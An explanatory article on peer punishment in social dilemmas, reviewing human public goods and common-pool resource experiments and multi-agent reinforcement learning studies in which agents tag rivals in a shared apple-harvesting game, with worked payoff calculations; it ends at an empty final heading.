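# Peer punishment among learning agents: how agents change one another's incentives by sanctioning

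## Social dilemmas, sanctions and learning agents

In peer punishment, one agent chooses to lower another's payoff, without orders from a central authority. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in laboratory games, where people with a common project can spend some of their own money to take money from someone who didn't contribute. The same problem later appeared in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Programs that each learn to maximise their own score tend to exhaust a shared resource or leave unrewarded work to one another. One remedy keeps each program's goal unchanged but lets the programs penalise each other, so that selfish behaviour no longer benefits them. Researchers have since tried this with agents built from large language models.

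*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma by two properties. Each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone gets a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. The definition compares payoffs only within each individual, so it doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Machine-learning researchers use the term a little more loosely. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) also includes games in which defecting gives a higher payoff only if the partner defects too. In these games, fear that the partner will defect can prevent cooperation even where greed would not.

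### A pot to fill and a pasture to graze

In a public goods game, players contribute to a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that became a standard design. Four players hold 20 tokens each and decide, all at once, how many to put in. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the three who didn't put it there. A player who contributes g tokens therefore ends the round with

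20 − g + 0.4 × (all the tokens in the pot).

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group receives 1.6 in total. With four players, any return per player between 0.25 and 1 creates the same conflict between individual and group interests. Below 0.25 the group loses by contributing, and above 1 contributors profit individually.

If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. A single free-rider among three full contributors gets 20 + 24 = 44 and leaves the others with 24 each. A lone contributor among three free-riders ends with 8. Keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains a player 20 × 0.6 = 12, whatever the others do.

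A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is open to all, and each unit taken leaves less for others. The problem is now reversed, in that people take too much. In Dawes's example, ten bulls on a common pasture reach 1,000 pounds each, but eleven reach only 900 because the grass runs short. If ten herdsmen own one bull each and one of them adds a second, he goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800. The other nine lose 100 pounds each, and the total falls from 10,000 to 9,900.

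With real resources, what agents take now affects what they can take later. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, separate the stock (the fish in the sea) from the flow (the new fish that the stock produces each season). Taking too much now shrinks the stock and every later flow. An agent that overfishes keeps the immediate gain, but everybody shares the later loss.

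### The price of a sanction

Now let the players of the pot game punish. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran it with a second stage: once the players have seen one another's contributions, each may assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. A point costs the player who assigns it 1 token and takes 3 from its target. The first amount is the fee and the second is the fine. (The prices are a design choice. In Fehr and Gächter's version a point took a tenth of the target's earnings, and assigning ten points to one player cost 30 tokens.)

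Four punishment points take away the 12 tokens gained by free-riding, reducing the free-rider's earnings from 44 to 32, the same as for contributing. A fifth point reduces them to 29, making free-riding the worse choice. Smaller offences take fewer points to deter. Someone who holds back 10 tokens gains 6, so two points cancel the gain and a third makes holding back the worse choice.

| One round | Would-be free-rider | One contributor | Each of the other two | Group total |
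|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One keeps everything, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| One keeps everything, one contributor assigns five points | 29 | 19 | 24 | 96 |
| All four keep everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The punisher ends that round with 19 tokens, less than if nobody had contributed. The group has also lost 20 tokens, 5 in fees and 15 in fines. Dawes objects to sanctions generally on these grounds: they use up resources, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth. Gains in later rounds can justify the loss. If the free-rider starts contributing, the punisher earns 32 tokens instead of 24 in every later round, a gain of 8 that exceeds the fee of 5 after one round. The group needs two rounds to make up its 20.

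But the two contributors who assigned no points also gain 8 in every later round, without having paid anything. One round after the conversion, the punisher has earned 51 tokens over the two rounds and each bystander has earned 56. Every contributor wants the free-rider punished, but by somebody else. Cooperating while leaving others to pay for punishing defectors is called second-order free-riding. If all three contributors wait, nobody punishes and the free-rider keeps its 44. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* starts from this problem. Some models include second-order free-riders by construction. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, a "peer punisher" contributes and pays for each defector it fines, while a "cooperator" contributes but never punishes.

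The payback argument also fails if the players know when the game ends. Punishing in the last round can't improve a later one, so a player who cares only about money won't do it. With no threat of punishment, nobody contributes in that round. Punishing in the round before is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter derived this prediction for players who are all rational and selfish, but found that people in their experiments punished anyway.

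Under these rules, players can spend deduction points on contributors as well as free-riders. Punishing a contributor is called antisocial punishment, though Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call it "unjust punishment". They also distinguish direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, from third-party punishment, in which the punisher had no part in the interaction it judges. All punishment in the four-player game is direct because everyone shares the pot.

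### What a learning agent makes of a fine

Games for learning agents are usually modelled as Markov games. At each step the world is in some state, which might include where every agent stands and which apples have grown. Each agent sees all or part of that state and picks an action. The actions, often combined with chance, determine the next state and give each agent a reward, which is a number. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it sees; in current systems a neural network usually computes it. An agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

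In a Markov game, often no single action can be identified as the cooperative one. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses several games, including Clean Up, a public goods problem in which apples grow only while some agents clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. A step to the left in that game is neither cooperation nor defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies, and classify policies by whether some measured tendency falls above or below a threshold. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of its cooperative and defecting policies are related in the same way as the payoffs of the two choices in a simple dilemma.

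Agents in these games can punish one another in two ways. The first follows laboratory experiments. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), an agent's total reward is its reward from the game, minus the fees it pays to punish others and the fines others impose on it. The second is tagging, also known as zapping, in which one agent hits another with a beam that removes or freezes it for some time steps. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, a hit doesn't change anyone's score directly. The fine is the apples the tagged agent can't harvest for 25 steps, and the fee is the apples the tagger could have harvested while it was chasing and aiming.

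The agents in most of this work are independent learners, which learn from their own observations and rewards and treat other agents as part of the environment. They don't reason about what the others are learning. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, another agent's learning appears to an independent learner only as a slow change in its environment.

A fine can change such an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no concept of punishment. Suppose a simplified learner in the four-player game has one estimate of the payoff from keeping its tokens and another of the payoff from contributing them, and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. (The Q-learning algorithm that both Leibo's and Perolat's teams used relies on this kind of update, with an added term for the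 value of the situation the action leads to.) The other three players always contribute, and the learner has come to estimate 44 for keeping and 32 for contributing. Then one of the three starts to assign it five punishment points whenever it keeps its tokens, which lowers the payoff from keeping to 29. After one punished round the estimate for keeping drops only to 42.5, so the learner keeps its tokens again. The estimate falls below 32 only after sixteen punished rounds. By then the punisher has spent 80 tokens, which it takes ten rounds of full contribution by the learner to recover. A learner that moved its estimate halfway towards each payoff would switch after three punished rounds.

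The conversion is also fragile. Learners of this type occasionally explore by trying a random action. If the converted learner happens to keep its tokens once and nobody punishes it, it receives 44, its estimate for keeping jumps back to 33, and free-riding looks better again. Over many rounds, if others punish a fraction p of offences, keeping brings 44 − 15p on average, which is less than 32 only when p exceeds 0.8. If each offence draws ten punishment points instead of five, p need only exceed 0.4.

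Tang and colleagues derive a similar condition for a learner that adjusts its probability of contributing in whichever direction raises its expected reward. In their example, five players have 1 token each and contributions to the pot are tripled. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token and so loses 0.4, which means that a fine above 0.1 from each of the other four players for defecting is enough to push the learner towards contributing. The fee for fining others does not affect this condition, because a player is assumed to pay it whether or not it contributes. The condition therefore explains when fines change their target's behaviour, but not why a self-interested agent would impose them.

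This second matter is harder for a punisher that is itself an independent learner. The agent pays the fee immediately, but the gain of 8 per round comes later, if at all, and also comes in rounds where the agent punishes nobody. Without a model of how the free-rider learns, the agent has little basis for connecting the gain to the fee, so it first learns that assigning points loses tokens. Tang and colleagues report that adding a punishing action to standard independent learners often fails to produce cooperation in sequential social dilemmas.

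### Changing payoffs, changing wants

In 1980, Dawes distinguished two families of remedy for social dilemmas. The first, which includes sanctions, changes the payoffs by attaching rewards or punishments to people's actions until the situation is no longer a dilemma. Dawes observed that nearly everyone who had proposed this expected a government to do it. In peer punishment, the players do it themselves. The second family relies on motives other than the payoff, such as altruism, norms and conscience. For example, someone who wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it faces the same payoffs as a robber but values them differently.

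For learning agents, the second family adds a term to the objective, which Mohamed and colleagues call a social preference. An agent with a benevolent preference adds to its own reward some multiple of the others' average reward. In the four-player game, free-riding gains it 12 tokens and reduces each other player's reward by 8, so it contributes once that multiple exceeds 1.5. An inequity-averse agent is penalised for earning more than others. A lone free-rider earns 20 tokens more than each contributor, so a penalty above 0.6 per token of lead is enough to make it contribute. No one pays a fee or a fine in either case. However, the designer must be able to write every agent's objective, since one unmodified agent among three altruists still earns 44 tokens by free-riding. The agents also need information about each other's rewards. Earlier methods let them read these rewards directly, while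 Mohamed and colleagues have each agent estimate them from what it would have earned in the other's place.

Fines and social preferences both enter the reward a learning agent maximises, but they come from different sources. A fine exists only if another agent imposes it, and when the fines stop, the agent can gain the 12 tokens again.

Something similar holds for people. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, began by identifying free-riders, participants who would contribute nothing no matter how much others gave. In a single round without punishment, the free-riders contributed 1.85 units on average, compared with 7.39 for participants willing to match others' contributions. When punishment was possible, the free-riders contributed nearly as much as the matchers. Weber and colleagues think it more likely that the free-riders expected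 others to give more and wanted to avoid the fine than that they had become more cooperative by disposition.

One agent can also combine the two families. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire its beam at those who take more than their share, so changing what one agent wants also changes the payoffs that the others face.

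## What costly punishment does in experiments with people

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that stayed together, players contributed 38% of their tokens on average without punishment and 85% with it. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, the averages were 19% and 58%. Participants fined a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the group's average.

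In a stable group, people might pay to punish a free-rider because they hope to earn the money back once the free-rider reforms. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They moved 240 students between groups so that no two people met twice, and charged them 1 unit of money to take 3 from someone else. If a free-rider reformed, only people in later groups benefited. The title calls this punishment "altruistic" because the punisher got no return. More than four in five participants still punished at least once within six rounds, and contributions were much higher when punishment was possible. Anger at free-riders seemed to drive the punishment.

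Punishment can raise a group's contributions and still lower its earnings, because the punisher pays a fee and the person punished pays a fine. In Fehr and Gächter's original experiment, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it in the early rounds and more in the last ones.

Do people themselves think punishment is worth having? Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end more than nine in ten had moved there and were contributing nearly everything, while the sanction-free group had emptied. With almost nobody left to fine, the sanctions cost very little by then. (Members of the sanctioning group could also reward one another, so the migration isn't purely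 a vote for punishment.)

### A commons with and without talk

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two economists had separated gross from net earnings some years earlier, in a common-pool resource game. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), the covenant is an agreement that the players talk their way to, and the sword is a fine. Eight people each divide some tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents a token, and a commons. If the group puts X tokens into the commons, each of them pays 23 − 0.25X cents. The group's gain over the safe investment is therefore

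X × (18 − 0.25X) cents.

The gain peaks at 324 cents when X is 36. At that point, one more token pays its owner nearly 14 cents and lowers the return on the owner's other tokens by only about 1 cent, while the other seven people lose about 8 cents in total. Self-interested players therefore keep adding tokens until each has 8 in the commons. The total is then 64, and the gain is 128 cents, 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, and above 72 the group earns less than it would have by leaving the commons alone.

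*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results as percentages of the maximum gain. When participants could neither talk nor punish, groups with 10 tokens per person reached 37%, close to the prediction for self-interested players, and groups with 25 tokens per person, who could do more damage, reached −3%. Participants said they had followed rules of thumb, such as investing more whenever the commons had paid over 5 cents in the last round. As a result, the group's investment rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules, and their investment rose and fell in the same way.

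The experimenters tried sanctions only in the 25-token version. After ten ordinary rounds, players could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. They did so often, especially when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. Players mostly fined heavy users, though a few fined light users they suspected of having fined them.

| 25 tokens per person | Gross gain, % of maximum | After fees and fines |
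|---|---|---|
| No talk, no sanctions | −3 | −3 |
| Sanctions, no talk | 39 | improvement wiped out |
| Talk before every round, no sanctions | 62 | 62 |
| One conversation, then sanctions | 85 | 69 |
| Groups that agreed on their own sanctions | 93 | 90 |

Players who could sanction one another but not talk restrained themselves, but paying for the sanctions used up everything they had gained by it. Groups that could talk but not sanction did much better, even though nothing held anyone to a promise. Players in these groups broke their agreements in 13% of cases, and in only 5% when they had 10 tokens each. They also used talk as a kind of punishment. Players knew only the group's total, so they scolded an unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"). This cost no money and was often enough to bring the culprit back into line.

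The bottom row comes from six groups of experienced players who met to decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four groups adopted a joint plan with fines attached and afterwards broke it only 4% of the time. The 90% net figure is from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009). The two groups that failed to agree reached 56%, with defections in 42% of cases. Because the groups sorted themselves, some of this difference may come from the people in them. Players who can agree on a fine would probably have restrained themselves fairly well without one.

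Some experiments have tested punishment with a resource that behaves more like a real one. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five collect tokens on a shared screen in real time. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained nearby, so a group that harvested greedily emptied the screen. Players could pay 1 token to take 2 from another player. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) describe a later version, in which four people steer avatars over a grid of 26 by 26 cells, press the space bar to pick up tokens worth 2 cents, and see every harvest and sanction as it happens. These are the human experiments that look most like the games researchers give to learning agents.

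People in the 2010 experiment paid to punish one another, but when they couldn't talk, punishment raised neither the gross harvest nor what was left after fees and fines. Harvests rose when players could talk, with or without sanctions. A news release on the study was titled *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, likewise found that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield in a game where returns are nonlinear, as they are in Ostrom's commons. They point out that the earlier successes came from linear games. This may matter because everyone in the pot game can see that a good player puts everything in. In a commons, the best amount to take is somewhere between nothing and everything, so players who haven't discussed it may not agree on who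 is taking too much.

Penalties from outside the group don't seem to replace discussion within it either. In a field experiment that Ostrom describes, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) let people from five Colombian villages discuss how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five other villages, the experimenters announced a limit set at the optimal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers with the limit harvested more than those who had only talked.

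### How long the group has to earn back the cost

Short experiments may end before a group has earned back what it spent on fees and lost to fines. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, ran a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds, with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions at both lengths, but it lowered average earnings over 10 rounds and raised them over 50. Players imposed most of the fines early on, and once nearly everyone contributed, the threat alone kept contributions up at almost no cost.

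The 50-round result is evidence against the complaint that punishment usually leaves groups poorer. However, *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games* (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2017) reports that other researchers also objected that the design gave people no proper opportunity to retaliate.

Even when punishment benefits the group, it may not benefit the person who pays to punish. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate (pay 1 so that the partner received 2, or 3 in a second version), defect (take 1 from the partner) or punish (pay 1 so that the partner lost 4). Adding the option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version and from 43% to 60% in the other, but average earnings hardly changed. The people who earned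 the most punished the least, and tended to respond to defection by defecting rather than punishing.

The correlation between punishing and earning less probably reflects some bad luck, because someone who keeps meeting defectors has more occasion to punish and also earns less. The game also had only two players. In a pair, a player can withhold cooperation from a defector without paying to punish. A contributor to a common pot can't single out the free-rider this way, because keeping tokens back hurts the other contributors just as much. So the finding doesn't show that punishers in larger groups overlooked a cheaper option. It is consistent with second-order free-riding, in which cooperators who leave punishment to others earn more than those who punish.

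In all these games players start every round with a fresh allowance. In Rockenbach and Wolff's experiment, players instead began with 20 tokens, and in each later round they could contribute up to what they had left from the previous one, plus 2. Contributions were still multiplied by 1.6, and a fine still cost the punisher about a third of its size, somewhat more for large fines. If everyone contributed everything, wealth would grow by 60% a round, so a single token destroyed in round 1 would cost the group about 7,500 tokens by round 20. Letting a free-rider carry on is also expensive, because the growth lost in one round compounds in later ones.

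Rockenbach and Wolff compared nine groups of four that could punish with nine that couldn't, and found no detectable difference in final wealth. The richest group could punish. Members of another group with punishment contributed an unusually large share of what they had, but fines kept reducing the amount they had left to contribute, and they finished about as poor as the second-poorest group without punishment. A third group could punish but hardly did, and its final wealth was about the median for groups without punishment.

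Groups that contributed more in the first round finished richer when there was no punishment, but first-round contributions did not predict final wealth when there was. How the group began to punish seemed to matter more. Where all the high contributors fined others in round 1, the targets often retaliated in the next rounds, and groups with such early retaliation tended to end up poorer. This last difference is tentative, since with nine groups it falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.063).

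### One experiment with 360 conditions

There are over 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). They disagree about how punishment affects earnings. It's hard to tell why, because the studies also differ in group size, length, fees, instructions and participants. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 design choices within one experiment, in which 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions.

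The preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) varied the design of the game across groups. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, and only some knew the number of rounds in advance. Each token in the pot returned between 0.06 and 0.7 tokens to each player. In some groups players could contribute any amount, while in others they had to contribute all or nothing. Their tokens started either in their own account or in the pot, from which they could withdraw them. Some groups could chat, some could see one another's earnings, and some could see who had punished or rewarded whom. The design also varied whether punishment and rewards were available, how many coins a unit of either cost, how much a coin spent on punishment destroyed, and how much a coin spent on a reward was worth to its recipient.

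The experiment tested every configuration with and without punishment. The first wave spread 320 conditions evenly over the space of possible games and ran each about once. The second wave tested 20 new, randomly chosen configurations (40 conditions) and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues placed each group's net earnings on a scale from 0, what the group would earn if nobody contributed, to 1, what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished or rewarded:

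normalised efficiency = (earnings − earnings under full defection) ÷ (earnings under full cooperation − earnings under full defection).

In the four-player pot game, the score runs from 0 at 80 tokens to 1 at 128 tokens. A round with one unpunished free-rider yields 116 tokens and scores 0.75, the same as the share of tokens contributed. Five deduction points lower the total to 96 tokens and the score to 0.33. The difference between the share contributed and the score is the loss from punishment.

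| Average | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Share contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions by 7 or 8 percentage points but lowered welfare. The welfare loss was clear in the first wave and just short of statistical significance in the second (p = 0.056). People contributed nearly three-quarters of their tokens even without punishment, which left limited room for gains.

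The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst case, a 44% loss, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best, a 43% gain. These figures are for clusters of similar games, because the first wave ran most conditions only once. In the better-measured second wave, the worst configuration again lost 44%, but the best gained 29%. Even these extremes are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the highest and lowest of twenty noisy estimates tend to include some of the noise. The team estimates that only a little over a third of the variation between configurations reflects real differences in the effect of punishment, and the rest is sampling error.

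Still, the variation was partly predictable. Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on the first wave, then used them to predict group earnings with punishment in the 20 new configurations from each game's design and the group's earnings without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero, with a term for every pair of design choices. It explained 53% of the variance. The averaged forecasts of 53 academics explained 2%, and those of 500 laypeople 5%, so both were barely more accurate than giving the average answer every time. The elastic net also outperformed every individual forecaster.

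Only six of the academics were recruited because they had written papers on these games, so the result doesn't quite show that the model predicts better than the field's specialists. Also, with 20 configurations to predict, the margin of error on the model's lead over the academics' average forecast just reaches zero.

To find out which design choices matter most, the team scrambled them one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat raised the error by 60%, over three times as much as any other choice. Chat always raised predicted earnings under punishment. So did the availability of rewards and a higher return per token, although scrambling rewards raised the error by 4.6% and scrambling the return hardly changed it. Scrambling whether tokens started in the pot had the second-largest effect, raising the error by 18%. Starting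 them in the pot made punishment work better when players could withdraw any amount but worse when they had to leave all or take all, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

Scrambling the number of rounds raised the error by 11.5%. Longer games improved the results of punishment only where players could chat, and the improvement was smaller where they could see one another's earnings. This seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton, whose players couldn't talk but still benefited from punishment over 50 rounds. Both results may hold, since the newer games stopped at 30 rounds and included groups of up to 20, but more rounds alone don't seem to be enough to make punishment beneficial in general.

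Surprisingly, the ratio of fine to fee, which experimenters have studied at length, was almost useless for predicting earnings. Ostrom's participants did punish more when the ratio was favourable, so a larger fine for the same fee may change how people punish without making the group richer on balance. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have learned the ratio's effect badly.

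MIT Sloan quotes Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the study's authors, on the "large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". Almaatouq advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in their own setting.

### Is there costly peer punishment outside the laboratory?

Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, makes a related objection much more forcefully, accepting that people in experiments pay to punish free-riders but doubting that this is what sustains cooperation outside them. Reports on small societies without a state describe a good deal of gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which require little sacrifice from the people who use them. They also describe groups acting together so that no single person bears the burden or the risk of revenge. Experiments with deduction points can show that people are motivated to punish, but fieldwork is needed to find out whether they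 do so where nobody has supplied a safe and anonymous way.

Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012) and Casari (2012) replied with field cases. Rockenbach and Wolff single out Mathew and Boyd's (2011) evidence on the Turkana, egalitarian nomadic herders in north-west Kenya. Turkana warriors raid cattle with hundreds of others, many of them strangers, and a man who deserts or hangs back can expect his age-mates to beat or fine him. This punishment is physical and costly, and no central authority imposes it. It is also collective, and follows a community discussion of whether the man deserves it. On Rockenbach and Wolff's reading, Guala and the critics agree that uncoordinated punishment by individuals isn't typical of societies without leaders. They still disagree about whether coordinated punishment is costly enough to need the kind of motive that the experiments revealed.

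Ostrom's field studies support the critics on how common sanctions are, but they support Guala on the form sanctions take. Ostrom reports that in every self-organised fishery and irrigation system her team coded, the users watched one another and sanctioned rule-breakers. In the systems that lasted, a first offence typically brought a very small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones. On farmer-run irrigation systems in Nepal, the farmers meet every year, make their own rules and appoint monitors. Ostrom adds that people in such settings rarely use sanctions that somebody else designed. These users resemble the laboratory groups that talked first and set their own fines much more than the groups that received a fee schedule and no chance to speak.

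## Tagging rivals out of a shared-resource game

Unlike the farmers in Ostrom's studies, who could meet and discuss who was taking too much water, the agents in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues can't talk. They can only move, collect apples and fire a beam at one another, and each learns only from the apples it collects itself. They exhaust the apples at first, but the stock recovers once they start using the beam. They seem to fire to get rivals out of the way, which fits the experiments better than the idea that they have learned to punish greed.

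### Apples that need neighbours

The game takes place on a grid, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it moves, turns, fires or stands still. Apples grow back only near other apples. The chance that an empty spot refills on a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
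|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never refills |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Thinning a dense patch therefore does little harm, but stripping it bare ends its production until the next episode. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone, it learned to harvest at a rate the apples could sustain. With other agents around, an apple left on the ground may go to a rival. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a collection of multi-agent test environments that includes a descendant of this game, that each agent then has an incentive to take the last apple before another agent does.

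An agent hit by the beam can't harvest for 25 steps. The hit doesn't directly change anyone's score, unlike a fine in Janssen's foraging game.

### Four measures of a group

A single agent's score is a poor indicator of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the number of apples agent i collects.

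| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | ΣRᵢ ÷ T | Apples the whole group collects per step |
| Equality | 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| ÷ (2N × ΣRᵢ) | How evenly the agents share the harvest |
| Sustainability | Average over agents of the mean step at which each collects its apples | Whether apples last into the later part of the episode |
| Peace | (NT − steps agents spend removed) ÷ T | Average number of agents in play |

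Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/N if one agent collects everything, which is about 0.08 with twelve agents. Sustainability is about 500 if the harvest is steady throughout the episode and about 250 if it is steady but ends at step 500.

The sustainability score depends on when agents collect apples, not how many they collect. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used these measures nine years later in a different apple game, where one group scored 508 on sustainability while collecting 0.77 apples per step and another scored 503 while collecting 4.59.

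Peace is also easy to misread. It measures the average number of agents available to harvest, so it falls when a beam hits an agent but not when a beam misses. Each hit removes an agent for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025. If each of twelve agents is hit ten times in an episode, peace falls from 12 to 9, and the apples have to support a quarter fewer harvesters on average.

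### Collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, a period Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", the agents harvest too slowly to deplete the stock, since they begin by moving at random and picking up whatever apples they run into. As a result, the group collects almost as much as it ever will. The agents also fire at random at first, but they gain nothing from it and soon learn to stop, so peace rises. Meanwhile, they get better at finding dense patches.

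By about episode 900, the agents have entered a "tragedy" phase, in which they pick apples so quickly that they use up all of them about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collect less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Each agent benefits from learning to pick faster, but when all of them do so, everyone harvests less.

The trend reverses at around episode 1,500, when "maturity" begins. Apples are now scarce, so an agent that removes a rival can take apples the rival would otherwise have taken. The agents learn to fire when apples are scarce, then when they are more and more plentiful. Peace declines steadily while efficiency and sustainability rise, eventually to slightly above where they started, when the agents moved at random. After 3,900 episodes, the apples last until the end of the episode.

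Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. The beam therefore seems to matter, although a reviewer of the paper had to ask how many runs the curves averaged. The comparison can't show why, because switching off the beam removes the threat of a hit and also lets all agents harvest all the time.

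### Fewer harvesters or more careful ones?

Punishment penalizes a particular behaviour so that the target stops doing it, while exclusion keeps others away from the resource however they behave there. Agents can use a beam for either purpose, and both can keep the apples from running out.

Perolat and colleagues explain the recovery by a smaller "effective population size". Removed agents don't pick apples, so the rest can harvest freely with less risk of exhausting the stock. On this account, sustainability can rise without any agent becoming more restrained, and it rises as peace falls because peace is a count of active harvesters.

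The beam can teach restraint only if agents are hit more often after greedy picking than after careful picking. Suppose an agent collects an apple every five steps and loses five apples' worth of picking time when hit. If greedy and careful picking each draw a hit one time in five, both lose the agent one apple on average, and greedy picking remains as attractive as before. If greedy picking draws a hit three times in five and careful picking one time in ten, the average losses are 3 apples and 0.5, so careful picking gains 2.5 apples relative to greedy picking. None of the four measures records what a target was doing before it was hit, so they can't distinguish these cases. The agents learn to fire when apples are scarce and a rival's absence is worth most, which suggests competition.

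The payoffs point the same way. Perolat and colleagues compared the harvests of taggers and non-taggers in groups with different numbers of each. After 3,000 episodes of training, tagging brought in more apples than not tagging, however many of the other agents tagged. Each agent therefore does best by tagging, although the group's average harvest peaks when seven of the twelve don't tag. (The same reviewer thought the peak in the graph was at six.)

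In the four-player pot game, the punisher finished behind the contributors who left the punishing to others. Here the tagger finishes ahead, so the group gets too much tagging rather than the shortage that second-order free-riding would cause. Tagging does help some bystanders. Once more than five agents don't tag, turning another tagger into a non-tagger lowers the harvests of the other non-taggers. This would be expected if taggers reduce competition for everyone, and it can happen without any agent having learned restraint.

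### Territory

The clearest evidence of exclusion comes from an experiment in which only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and kept the apples there growing. It collected more than they did, and the other eleven mostly exhausted the apples elsewhere. If the tagger had been policing over-harvesting, one might expect the others to harvest more carefully, although a single agent may have been unable to patrol the whole map.

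An agent that owns a territory has a reason to leave some apples unpicked, because they will still be there later, along with the new apples they help to produce. The owner is therefore back in the position of the agent that trained alone. Perolat and colleagues note that lobster fishers also divide their grounds into territories, as did people in a laboratory game much like this one.

Another experiment gave all twelve agents the beam and varied how easily they could defend an area. In the first version, walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each. The second had the same walls but denser, faster-growing apples in one corner. The third had two extra entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the less equal the harvests were.

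The researchers then tracked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. When the regions were equally productive and each had one entrance, that agent eventually lost its lead. When one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave an agent no such advantage. In these games, walls that make conservation easier for an owner also make the outcome less equal.

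### What would count as punishment?

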